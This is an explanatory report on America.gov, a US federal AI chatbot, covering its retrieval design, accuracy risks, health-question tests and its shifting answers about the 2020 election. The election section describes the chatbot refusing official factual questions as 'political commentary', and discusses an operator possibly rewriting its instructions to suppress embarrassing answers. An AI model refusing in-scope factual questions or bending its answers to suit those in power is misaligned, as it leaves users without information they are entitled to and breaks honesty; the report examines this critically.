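# Privacy, trust and accuracy concerns about the America.gov AI chatbot

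## What America.gov is and how it answers a question

America.gov is a United States federal government website with an AI chatbot that answers questions about government services. It opened on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump presented it in Washington and signed an executive order to make it the common entrance to federal services online. The chatbot only gives information for now, but the government wants people to apply, renew and enrol through the site from 2027. People worry about whether its answers are right, whether they can trust answers that the government of the day can alter (the chatbot began refusing political questions within hours of opening), and what happens to the personal details they type, upload or, later, sign in with.

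The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other federal agencies, operates America.gov. The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built it, as Scribner reported in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026). Trump set up the studio in August 2025 to cut duplicated design spending and improve the public's dealings with government services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Its head, Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, joined the administration that year in the new post of chief design officer, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026).

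America.gov's answers come from commercial language models, AI systems that write text by predicting likely continuations, rather than from AI the government built itself. Gebbia told CNBC that the site uses two of them, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stan noted in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026) that Google confirmed its part in a blog post. Scribner found that the site does not prominently identify its models. It is unclear how the site divides work between them. One might write the answers while the other checks them or serves as a backup, or each might handle part of the traffic. This matters because two models can write different answers from the same government page.

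Visitors to America.gov see a chat box with a few suggested questions, such as how to change an address with the Postal Service. They don't need an account. The topics Scribner mentions include replacing a Social Security card, registering to vote, comparing Medicare plans and buying a national park pass. People can also speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, or upload a PDF, such as a letter from an agency, and ask what it means (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). They can then rate the reply, copy it or ask a follow-up.

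The chatbot turns away some requests for financial, tax or legal advice, and according to its own pages, the site excludes campaign and party information, although the White House's press release invited Americans to "ask any question". When Axios tried one of the site's suggested questions, about how to invest in a child's future, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment advice but then described methods that families typically follow, including Trump Accounts.

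America.gov plans to let people "complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place" next year. Its page of coming features gives examples that include enrolling in Medicare, applying for a passport and finding a federal job. Scribner gives the date as early 2027, while Stan and Oberoi give only the year. CNN's launch report, which Slashdot's *Trump Administration Launches New AI-Powered 'America.gov' Website* (2026) reprinted, has the most advanced functions arriving at "some point in 2027". That report is a little confusing about what the tool can do now, because it describes uploading a résumé for a government job as something the tool will now allow, then states that the current version can only do "answers". Oberoi explains more clearly that the chatbot can guide a person through an application but cannot file it.

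### The government's case for a single site

The argument for America.gov starts from the complaint that federal websites are hard to use, which few of their users would dispute. Trump's 2025 order creating the National Design Studio, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design*, described a "sprawling ecosystem of digital services" that had fallen behind in usability, and pointed to the time the public loses navigating it. America.gov's slogan, "29,000 websites into one", addresses that complaint.

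Reports differ on how many sources America.gov draws on. Oberoi writes of more than 29,000 official sources, Stan of about 29,000 government websites, and CNN of access to "dozens of federal websites" through a single point. A source might be a whole website, a section of one or a single page, so the figure is uncertain. Whatever the exact count, a person who has lost a document or whose spouse has died often does not know which agency to contact, which makes a directory of agencies of little use. A chatbot lets the person describe the problem in their own words and matches it to an agency. At the launch Trump promised to make it "dramatically easier, faster, and more convenient" to get what people need. Google expects its model to help more than 100 million people reach public resources.

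The idea predates this administration. When President Biden signed an order on customer experience in December 2021, GSA (2021) committed to developing a digital "federal front door" that would include USA.gov, the government's older information portal. America.gov shares that aim and the front door metaphor. But a language model now writes the reply, whereas an older portal would mostly have sent the visitor to a page that agency staff had written.

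Some former government technology leaders think a front door is too small a goal. *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) reports their proposal to change the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state benefit programmes. The proposal matters little for the current site, since explaining how to replace a card requires no eligibility system. It matters much more for the 2027 version, because a well-designed form does not help an applicant very much if the office processing it takes as long as before to decide.

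### What the executive order requires

The plans for 2027 rest on Executive Order 14432, the America.gov order, which the Federal Register printed on 2 October at 91 FR 63121. Its central phrase is "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government", as quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a blog post on that day's Register. According to the summary in Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, a law firm's running list of presidential actions, the order assigns the job of establishing the portal to GSA, the National Design Studio and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies.

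OMB has 90 days from the signing, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services. That leaves little time to deliver the promised forms and renewals by early 2027, because an agency that receives its instructions in the last days of December would have only weeks or a few months to build, test and secure a connection. Agencies may well have started earlier, and a handful of showcase services could be ready long before the rest, but "some point in 2027" looks like the safer date to plan around.

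The duty to connect covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, though the threshold doesn't prevent agencies from connecting smaller services by choice. Trump excluded tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the services of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and those of the intelligence agencies. The threshold and exclusions mean that America.gov will cover less than its "one place" slogan suggests. Tax filing, for example, is one of the most common dealings adults have with the federal government, and it will stay where it is.

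These limits apply to transactions, not to the questions the chatbot will answer, so the exclusion of tax filing does not by itself bar it from using IRS pages to answer a question about a deadline. The order also makes Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, the way to sign in to the connected services, and disclaims any "centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

Section 2(e) of the order contains a promise that the "super intelligence" used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. The order uses that term instead of "artificial intelligence" because Trump signed a second order the same day, Executive Order 14434, instructing the executive branch to use the new name for what federal law already defines as AI. The promise is broad, and before anyone could be held to it, OMB or GSA would have to define what counts as an accurate answer and how often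 the chatbot must give one.

### One question, from the chat box to the reply

When someone asks America.gov "How do I replace my Social Security card?", several programs run before the reply appears. The site's published explanations and officials' remarks confirm some of these steps. The others are inferred from how chatbots of this type are usually built, and America.gov may differ in its details.

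The system begins with retrieval, which means finding relevant source pages and giving them to the language model to answer from. On its "how it works" page, which Scribner quotes, the site promises, "Every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources." How the system searches those websites is not confirmed, but typically a program has already cut the pages into passages of a few paragraphs and converted each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then converts the question in the same way and picks the handful of passages whose numbers are closest to it. Many systems add a keyword search, which is better at catching exact names and form numbers.

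For the question about the Social Security card, a good search would return the Social Security Administration's page on replacement cards. It might also return pages on getting a first card for a newborn, correcting the name on a card, and replacing a lost Medicare card, because they use many of the same words as the question.

The replies show traces of this search. The newsletter writer J.C. Bruce asked the chatbot whether Mexico had paid for the border wall, and it replied that it "did not find an official U.S. source" for such a payment (Bruce, 2026, *We now have a website to navigate questions about our government*). A system that searches before it writes would be expected to answer this way, but the reply is weak evidence on its own because a language model can produce the same sentence without searching.

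Next, the system puts together the text the model will work from. This normally includes the retrieved passages, the user's question with any earlier turns of the conversation, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and users do not see. If the user has uploaded a letter, its text goes in as well. Nearly all commercial chatbots have a system prompt, and one for a service like this would typically tell the model to rely on the supplied passages, cite them, write plainly and decline certain subjects. The stock refusal to give "investment, tax, or legal advice" is the kind of sentence such a prompt produces, though a separate filter in front of the model could produce it too.

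The chatbot's builders shape some replies directly. A user who types "play Minecraft" gets a rewritten version of the poem that ends the game, with the player turned into a "constituent", according to Stan, which cites a TechCrunch report. A search of official websites would not turn up that reply, so it is an exception to the claim that every answer comes from official sources. The joke is harmless, but the operator could use the same method to fix any other reply in advance.

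The model then composes new sentences a fragment at a time, basing each fragment on the supplied text and what it has written so far, so two people who ask the same thing may get different wording. In Oberoi's example, the answer to a question about claiming Social Security retirement benefits covered how early a person can apply, whether they can apply online, the age at which benefits can start and what information to have ready. A reply about the card would presumably cover the documents to bring and where to apply. Specific questions should get better answers than vague ones, and the site encourages users to be specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances".

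The chatbot's replies are confirmed to include links, and reporters who tried the site saw them. In most systems of this type, the program numbers the passages before passing them to the model, and the model marks which passage supports each statement. A link therefore shows where the system looked, but the linked page may not support the sentence next to it. The site advises visitors to double-check important information.

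Finally, America.gov may cache its answers, which means storing a reply and showing it again when a question recurs instead of having the model write a new one. Busy services often do this to save money and time, and it would suit America.gov because thousands of visitors will click on the same suggested questions. If the site keeps replies for up to two hours and an agency corrects its page at noon, the chatbot could still show the old information shortly before two o'clock. That delay would seldom matter for a question about a Social Security card, but it could matter a good deal for an evacuation notice or on the last day of an enrolment period. A cached reply may therefore fall short of the "up-to-date answer" the White House promised.

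### Where a mistake can enter

An answer about the card can be wrong because the source page is wrong. The agency's page may name an office that has closed or omit a document that staff now ask for. The system then finds the right page, the model repeats it accurately, and a user who follows the link to check the answer finds the same mistake there. GSA can do little about this alone, since the page belongs to another agency. Trump's 2025 order criticised the usability and appearance of federal websites, not their accuracy, but agencies often haven't checked the content of pages they haven't redesigned in years.

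An answer can also be wrong because the search picked the wrong page. Suppose someone who has recently married wants the card in a new name but doesn't say so. Nothing in the question would point the search to the page on name changes, so the reply will describe an ordinary replacement. That reply may be accurate but still wrong for this person. A clerk would probably ask whether the name is staying the same. A chatbot can ask too, if its builders have set it up to do so, but one designed to answer at once has less opportunity to.

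The model may also misstate the content of a correct and relevant page, in an answer that reads as smoothly as a correct one. It can drop a condition, so that "you may apply online if" becomes "you may apply online". It can merge two passages about different groups of people. Where the passages leave a gap, it can fill it with something learned in training, which may be years old or may never have been true.

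The links help users catch some of these mistakes more than others. Someone who opens the page and compares it with the reply will usually catch a misreading. They may not notice that the chatbot chose the wrong page, because the page is genuine and matches the reply, and they would have to know that a different page exists. Comparing the two won't reveal an error in the source page itself. The links also help only people who open them, and much of the site's appeal is not having to read the pages.

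The chance of error also grows with each step. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the source page is correct 98% of the time, the search picks the right page 98% of the time, and the model reads it correctly 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three go well in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 of cases, or about 94%. About 6% of answers would then have something wrong with them, although a test of any single step would find errors only 2% of the time.

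Outside testers often cannot tell which part of the system failed. On launch day, the Associated Press found that the chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although the administration had already renamed that department the Department of War. The old name might have come from a government page that still used it, from a search that favoured an old page over a new one, or from the model's training. Each cause would need a different fix, and only someone with access to the system's internal logs could tell which was needed. Outside testers can still open every link, vary the personal details in the question, and ask it again after more than two hours, in case the first reply came from a cache.

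## The first outside tests: a technology reviewer and a physician

Journalists were the first people outside the government to test America.gov, and several published within about a day of its opening. Most asked it about politics, but one, a technology reviewer, judged the site as a product, and another, a physician, asked it several dozen health questions.

### A useful chatbot and a promised service

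Eric Hal Schwartz called the site useful in TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* (30 September 2026), but he was not sure he trusted where it was going. He expected almost anyone who has dealt with the federal government to see the appeal of stating a goal and letting software work out which office handles it. He found the chatbot familiar, a large box for typing questions with well-known AI models behind it. He was uneasy about the plan to extend the site to passports, Medicare, Social Security and government jobs, which, according to the article's subheading, "will require a lot more trust".

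Schwartz is right to separate the two. Someone who gets a wrong answer about passport photos today can still read the State Department's own page, and the worst result is probably a rejected photo. An application is harder to take back. The applicant would have handed over identity documents, and a mistake in the details could delay a passport or leave someone in the wrong Medicare plan for months. Good answers from the present chatbot are weak evidence that a later version will handle applications well, because software can explain a form correctly and still submit it with errors. But software might also fill in forms more reliably than it answers questions, since forms have fixed fields that ordinary software can check more easily than free text. Its reliability will depend largely on how much of the form-filling the government leaves to a language model.

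Others doubt that the services will arrive on time, or at all. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, pointed out that the site is not yet connected to federal agencies' services, and called it an open question whether and when it would work as advertised. Legum writes a newsletter critical of Trump, but the doubt is not limited to the president's opponents. Jay Rogers titled his 16 October column for the conservative site Townhall *America.gov Built a Front Door. Show Us the House* (2026).

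The column appeared less than three weeks after the launch, when OMB still had more than two months to tell agencies how to connect, so the lack of services then was not a sign of failure. The scale of the job is a better reason for doubt. Legum reports that Trump spoke at the launch of more than 10,000 federal forms, and an agency must be able to accept each form that moves to the site. A few popular services working well by the middle of 2027 would be a respectable result, though well short of the slogan.

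### A refusal followed by suggestions

Even with the present chatbot, it can be hard to decide what counts as a mistake. When Scribner asked about investing for a child, for example, the chatbot declined to give advice and then described what families typically do. The site itself suggests that question, so its builders invited visitors to ask something the chatbot would answer with a disclaimer.

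A financial adviser might find both halves of the reply proper, since telling a parent about Trump Accounts (tax-favoured investment accounts for children, created by a 2025 law) is different from advising the parent to open one. Many readers will miss the difference, though, and take a list of what families typically do as a recommendation. A government website can properly describe a government programme, even one that carries the president's name. But a chatbot that draws only on official pages will usually have more information about the government's own schemes than about private alternatives, so a parent who wants to compare them will need other sources as well.

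A tester could record this reply as a refusal, a correct answer, or a breach of the site's own rule against advice. Each would give a different score, which is a reason to be careful with any tally of a chatbot's right and wrong answers, including the next one.

### Thirty-seven health questions

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder asked the site 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder is an internist, epidemiologist and infectious disease specialist who reports on medicine for CBS News. Most visitors can do little more than compare a reply with the page it links to, but a physician can also compare it with the medical evidence.

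She contrasted her test with remarks that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, had made on the day of the launch. At a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". He gave the example of someone who hears that a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, then learns from an AI that it does not.

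Kennedy was talking about AI in general. A chatbot that can draw on medical journals and foreign health agencies might well serve as a second opinion on an American official's recommendations, and such systems have become good at diagnosis. America.gov, however, promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and Gounder notes that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A patient who asks it to check the CDC's advice may get the same advice again. That can help if a neighbour or a video has told the patient something alarming, but it is not an independent check.

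The restriction to official sources is useful because it should keep out supplement sellers, anonymous forums and clinics advertising miracle cures, all of which a general web search can turn up. The site also assures visitors, in a line Scribner quotes, that "the accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties". This addresses a reasonable worry about advertisers and AI companies, but it doesn't cover the agencies that write the pages, because they are not third parties.

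### Matching a source and being correct

People who build systems of this kind often measure what they call faithfulness, which is whether a reply states only what the retrieved passages support. This is convenient because a second language model can compare thousands of replies with their passages overnight, without special knowledge of Medicare or measles. A physician who marks a reply judges whether it is true. The two measures usually agree because most government pages are right about most things, but they differ when a page is wrong or experts dispute it.

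The CDC's page on vaccines and autism is a clear example. For years it stated that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism spectrum disorder. On 19 November 2025, according to Black Enterprise (2025), the agency reversed its position and wrote at the top of the page that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* said the change echoed ideas Kennedy had promoted, and reported scientists' view that the suggested link has no basis in evidence.

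KFF Health News reported that Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, wrote the next day that vaccines for measles, polio, hepatitis B and other childhood diseases "will not cause autism". The Autism Science Foundation, the Autism Society of America and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network condemned the new page. Large studies going back more than twenty years have found no higher rate of autism among children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Parents often first notice signs of autism in a child's second year, around the age at which children receive several vaccines, so some will notice signs soon after a vaccination by coincidence.

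The new wording is hard to mark as simply false. A very large study can show that any effect must be smaller than some tiny amount, but no study can show that the effect is exactly zero. The same is true of any other suspected cause of autism that researchers have investigated and dismissed. So the sentence is technically true, but it leaves most readers with the false belief that the question is open in a way that should worry them.

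Suppose a parent asks America.gov whether vaccines cause autism, and the system retrieves a page with that wording. If the model repeats the wording, its reply will pass an automatic check for faithfulness to the source, and the linked page will support it, but a physician would mark it wrong or at least misleading. If the model instead relies on its training and writes that vaccines do not cause autism, the physician will mark the reply right, but it will fail the automatic check as unsupported. On this question, making the chatbot more faithful to its sources would make its answer worse. GSA could therefore publish an accurate and excellent faithfulness score while Gounder published an equally accurate list of medical errors.

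We cannot assume that this page caused any particular wrong answer in Gounder's test. The chatbot may have used another page or misread an accurate one, and the CDC can revise its wording again as quietly as it did in 2025. Officials and scientists also disagree on topics other than vaccination. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) checked what Kennedy said on television that summer and found false, misleading or baseless claims about the origins of Lyme disease and of a common respiratory virus, about the COVID-19 pandemic, and about taking acetaminophen in pregnancy. The vaccine page shows that an agency's web pages can change to match a secretary's remarks, and a chatbot that answers from those pages would then pass the change on to everyone who asks.

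It is hard to say what GSA should do about a disputed page. It could instruct the chatbot to overrule the CDC on vaccines, but then the agency that runs the government's shared websites would be deciding a medical question, and people who welcomed that might object strongly if it did the same on another subject. It could widen the search to include PubMed, a federal website that indexes medical research and lists many of the studies that found no link. The chatbot could then use only official sources without being limited to official opinions. Or the chatbot could name the agency behind each claim and give the date of the page, so that readers at least know whose position it is.

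That last option is modest and probably the easiest to defend, but it has a drawback. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes recent research in which people became more willing to share false claims when they were attributed to an authoritative source. It also reports evidence that people may place more trust in conversational AI. Neither finding concerns America.gov, but the site is conversational and has a government address, so a note that reads "according to the CDC" may lead more readers to trust an answer than to question it.

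### What a few dozen questions can show

One wrong answer, recorded with its question and date, proves that the chatbot can make that error. The operator can then look for the cause, and other people can check whether the error still occurs. Gounder established at least that much, on topics where a wrong answer can lead a parent to skip a vaccine. Her results do not give the chatbot's error rate across all visitors' questions, and marking the answers more carefully would not have changed that.

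Thirty-seven questions are too few to estimate the chatbot's error rate precisely. Suppose a tester drew 37 questions at random from everything people type into the site and got four wrong answers (a hypothetical figure, not Gounder's count). The error rate in that sample would be 11%, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to about 25%. Estimating a rate of around 10% to within two percentage points takes about 860 questions.

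The testers also did not choose their questions at random. A physician testing a health chatbot naturally asks about autism and vaccines, where she has reason to expect problems. Reporters did the same with politics on launch day. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) found that the answers contradicted many of the president's claims. To use invented figures again, suppose a chatbot gets 30% of contested questions wrong and 2% of routine ones. If one question in twenty is contested, its overall error rate is 3.4%, and a test of only contested questions would give a rate almost nine times too high. A test of only routine questions, such as how to change an address, would give 2%, which is too low.

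Choosing hard questions, as Gounder did, is a good way to find dangerous errors. A wrong answer about measles does far more harm than a wrong price for a national park pass, and averaging the results obscures that difference.

The chatbot was also changing while people tested it. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found on 30 September that some users got answers to political questions while others got refusals. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a similar retreat soon after the launch. Nothing suggests that the operator altered the health answers in the same way. But Gounder published little more than a day after the site opened, and a reader who repeats her questions in December may get better or worse replies, so any score for America.gov should include the date of the test.

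Other chatbots have had a more systematic health test. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises a study that put the same kinds of question to five of them, including Gemini and Grok, in February 2025. The study asked ten questions in each of five fields, such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition, and half of the answers were problematic. That figure is very weak evidence about America.gov, because the models were far older, they were not working from government pages, and the researchers deliberately chose fields already full of misinformation. The design is still worth copying, because putting the same questions to each new version will give comparable results.

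The chatbot's answers about benefits need this kind of test more than its answers about politics do. Many people will use the site to ask what they can claim, and a wrong answer can cost them money, yet the early trials concentrated on elections and health. The nearest evidence comes from another system, the AI that answers Social Security's national telephone line. AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, called it about 25 times in a trial it described as unscientific. On some calls, the AI could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment for older or disabled people with low incomes that has different rules on eligibility and amounts.

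A good first question for America.gov would test for that confusion, because the two programmes share an agency and much of their vocabulary, so a search for one could easily return a page about the other. A proper test would use several hundred such questions, written with people who advise claimants for a living, and would change one detail at a time, such as the claimant's age or marital status. The testers would mark each reply against the law, the agency's manuals and the linked page, count refusals separately, and repeat the set every few months. GSA could do this more cheaply than anyone else because it can see what visitors ask. It would be sensible to publish the results before the site begins to take applications.

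## Answers about the 2020 election that changed within a day

America.gov's answers about recent politics were less stable than its health answers, which depended largely on what an agency had written. The clearest case is the 2020 presidential election, which Joe Biden won and Trump falsely claims was stolen from him. On launch day the chatbot named Biden as the winner, then declined to answer. Over the next day and a half it did both, depending on who asked and when.

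### Two days of answers and refusals

The first replies were direct and correct. When Variety asked on 29 September who had won, the chatbot replied, "Joseph R. Biden Jr. won the 2020 U.S. presidential election." *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reports that it cited the National Archives, which records 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump. When the Associated Press asked about fraud, the chatbot replied that official sources showed isolated crimes but no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome. Axios asked about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and about Barack Obama's birthplace, and both answers contradicted Trump, who spent years promoting the theory that Obama was not born in the United States.

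The chatbot began refusing to answer while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the election again, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. ABC News last updated its copy of the AP report at noon Eastern time, so the refusals had probably started by then.

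The changes did not reach everyone. Marc Elias, a lawyer whose firm represents the Democratic Party in election cases, tried the site that afternoon. He writes in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* that the chatbot told him Biden had won, in the same words Variety had reported.

At around 9:15 a.m. on Wednesday 30 September, an Axios reporter asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election. It answered that it did "not provide political commentary, including election results". It similarly refused to answer her questions about 6 January and Obama's birthplace, she writes in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026). The chatbot also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in north-west Arkansas directly that Biden had won.

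On Tuesday, CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale listed the chatbot's contradictions of Trump on subjects from grocery prices to South Korea's payments for American troops. On Wednesday, he found that it would no longer answer questions about the election, inflation or "numerous other topics", according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The news agency AFP got a slightly different result that day. The chatbot refused a question about election fraud that it had answered on Tuesday, but it still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, The Straits Times reported. Dale had asked nearly the same question, about Trump's claim to have inherited the worst inflation in history.

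By about 4:45 that afternoon, when Axios published its story, Lotz was again getting direct answers to all three of her questions. Few if any later tests have been published, so it is unclear how the chatbot has answered since.

### What officials told reporters

The White House did not explain the refusals. After Dale asked on Tuesday about the answers that contradicted Trump, an official told him that updates to the site would bring "the most accurate information from the federal government". The official added that the administration had "been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). On Wednesday, Axios received a similar statement about updates. The updates could include a new instruction to avoid politics, but almost any new website could promise updates. Accuracy is also an odd reason for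 withdrawing this answer, because the answer was accurate.

GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the site's guardrails, the rules and filters that limit what a chatbot will write. As a result, it was unclear whether anyone changed the settings on either day, who asked for any change, and which model wrote each reply. The chatbot told Axios that it could not share its internal instructions.

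A fuller reply from the chatbot would have been weak evidence of why its answers changed, because a language model usually has no record of why its operator changed it. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI platforms answer voters, describes a similar change in Google's AI. From about 2 February 2026, it gave lists of links instead of written summaries, especially for election questions. When the researchers asked why, its reply cited better accuracy and an effort to make AI search easier to earn money from. Both reasons may have been correct, but the AI could equally have been generating plausible ones.

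### Explanations that need no change of policy

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, told Axios that the changes could have benign causes, including chance. A language model's output is partly random, so a question that is borderline "too political" may get an answer one time and a refusal the next, "purely probabilistically". If so, the instruction to avoid political commentary may have been in the system prompt from the start, and the model applied it inconsistently to questions about the election result.

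Chance easily explains why New Jersey and Arkansas got different replies on the same morning. It is a weaker explanation for the Axios reporter's own results, three refusals in the morning and three answers in the afternoon. If the chatbot refuses each of her questions with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of that pattern is *p*³(1 − *p*)³, which is at most 1 in 64, when *p* is one half. But the independence assumption is doubtful. If she asked all three morning questions in one conversation, the model's input for the second would have included its first refusal, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Reporters are also more likely to write about striking patterns. So 1 in 64 overstates the case against chance, but the clustering of the refusals does suggest a shared cause.

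Nesting also suggests that Gemini and Grok handle such questions differently. If each receives part of the traffic and one is more restrictive on political questions, the reporter may have reached the stricter model in the morning and the more lenient one in the afternoon. A surge of visitors on launch day could have pushed traffic from one model to the other without anyone intending to change the election answers. This explanation fits the results well. Its main weakness is that the testers from the first few hours whose results reached the press all seem to have got direct answers. If the explanation is right, either those testers all happened to reach the more lenient model or the site was then using mostly one model.

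He also mentioned cached answers, which America.gov may keep for up to two hours. A cache cannot cause a refusal, but it can make a chance refusal look like a policy. If the model happens to refuse the first person who types "Who won the 2020 election?" after the old reply expires, everyone who types the same words may see that refusal until it expires too. Variety and Elias could have received identical sentences from a cache, although the model might easily produce such a short sentence twice.

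Caching could not have played a larger role, because stored replies expire within two hours. Tuesday's direct answers would have expired long before Wednesday morning, and Wednesday morning's refusals would have expired before late afternoon. Caching also does not explain why refusals on several subjects appeared together, since each question would normally have its own stored reply.

The wording of the question made some difference. An Axios journalist in Jacksonville, Florida, asked who won the election, then asked what federal sources said about who won, and got different responses. Mentioning federal sources might well lead the model to treat the question as a request for official information. Even so, the chatbot refused on Wednesday morning to tell Lotz what "official government documents" said about 6 January. Wording also cannot explain why AFP got opposite results when it asked the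 same question about fraud on both days.

### The case for a changed instruction

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the new version can apply to every later conversation. That would explain why refusals appeared on several subjects at once, within hours of the first embarrassing headlines. The varied wording of the refusals also fits this explanation. The chatbot declined "political questions" on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it declined "political commentary, including election results" for one reporter and "political commentary or analysis of past elections" for another. A simple filter would typically return one fixed message, whereas a model following a general instruction writes a new refusal each time. The reply to "play Minecraft" that Stan described shows that the builders also write some replies in advance, but these varied refusals don't look prewritten.

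A single switch at midday on Tuesday would have prevented the direct answers that Elias got that afternoon and the colleague in Arkansas got the next morning. Operators often try a change on some of their servers first, and they can withdraw it if it causes trouble. A partial change on Tuesday, withdrawn on Wednesday afternoon, would match nearly everything the reporters saw. But an explanation based on partial changes can be adjusted to match almost any set of results, so the good fit is only weak evidence. Google or xAI could also have altered their models or filters without a government request.

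A change to the settings somewhere seems the most likely cause of the refusals, with chance and perhaps caching adding to the confusion. But the two-model explanation is a serious alternative, and some headlines claimed much more than the evidence supported. Fortune ran the Associated Press report, Weissert and colleagues' *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), under a headline that continued "then the White House made the chatbot stop answering". The Associated Press had reported only that the site began modifying its answers. Dale wrote more cautiously that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and AFP called it unclear.

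Rumman Chowdhury, the founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, acknowledged that the answers might be varying by chance, but she worried that the guardrails could also be making the output "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants". The refusals would suit Trump, since the true answers embarrassed him and his opponents were enjoying them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had posted a screenshot on launch day, commenting that it was finally "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

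If the aim was political alignment, it was poorly carried out. The chatbot still contradicted Trump about inflation, at least in its replies to AFP, and by Wednesday afternoon it was again naming Biden as the winner. It did not adopt Trump's version of the election in any of the replies that reporters published. But an official who wanted to spare the president embarrassment would not need the chatbot to repeat his claim, because a refusal to answer would also keep the official result off a government page.

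The choice of questions makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot was set up to favor Trump or to avoid politics altogether. Reporters mostly asked about matters on which official sources contradict Trump, so nearly every refusal they recorded was convenient for him, and either setup would have produced the same refusals. To tell the difference, someone would have had to ask at the same time whether Bill Clinton was impeached, or who won in 2016 and 2024.

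### The neutrality rules for federal AI

Rules on political bias in the government's AI already existed when America.gov launched. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It mainly concerns diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as an ideology that, in AI, includes "the suppression or distortion of factual information". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a research and education group, called the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning.

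In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for carrying out the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a language model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

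An agency that buys a language model must write these principles into the contract and can end it if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The vendor must then pay to remove its system, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains. For contracts signed before the memo, OMB asks agencies to add the terms where practicable, and at the latest before extending the contract. Agencies have been passing the rules on to their own buyers, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in a May letter.

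Refusing to discuss the 2020 election can comply with the two principles, since a refusal is not a false statement and neither principle requires a chatbot to answer every question. A service that helps people renew passports has good reasons to stay out of politics, as a passport clerk does. If the site had declined all such questions from the first day and explained the rule, few people could have called that partisan.

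The refusals on 30 September are harder to defend. The chatbot told the Axios reporter that it answered questions about government services "and official information", then classed election results as political commentary. But the 2020 result is official information and so within the site's scope, and the National Archives publishes it on a page that the chatbot had cited the day before. Reliable sources agree on who won, so the truth-seeking principle does not justify hesitation either.

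Whether the refusals were neutral depends on how the chatbot treated comparable questions. OMB's memo lets agencies request evidence from vendors that could help check this, including tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. Questions about the results of the 2016 and 2020 elections would make a good pair. Giving one result and withholding the other would be a fairly clear departure from neutrality, whatever the cause.

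A refusal rule can also block questions that matter to voters. On launch day, five weeks before the midterm elections, Elias asked whether armed federal agents may be at polling places. The chatbot replied that federal law generally bars "troops or armed men" from them and mentioned the penalties. A voter deciding whether it is safe to go to the polls needs that answer, but the question could also be considered political because the Democratic Party was suing the administration over the matter. A model that has just started avoiding election questions may not distinguish political questions from practical ones very well.

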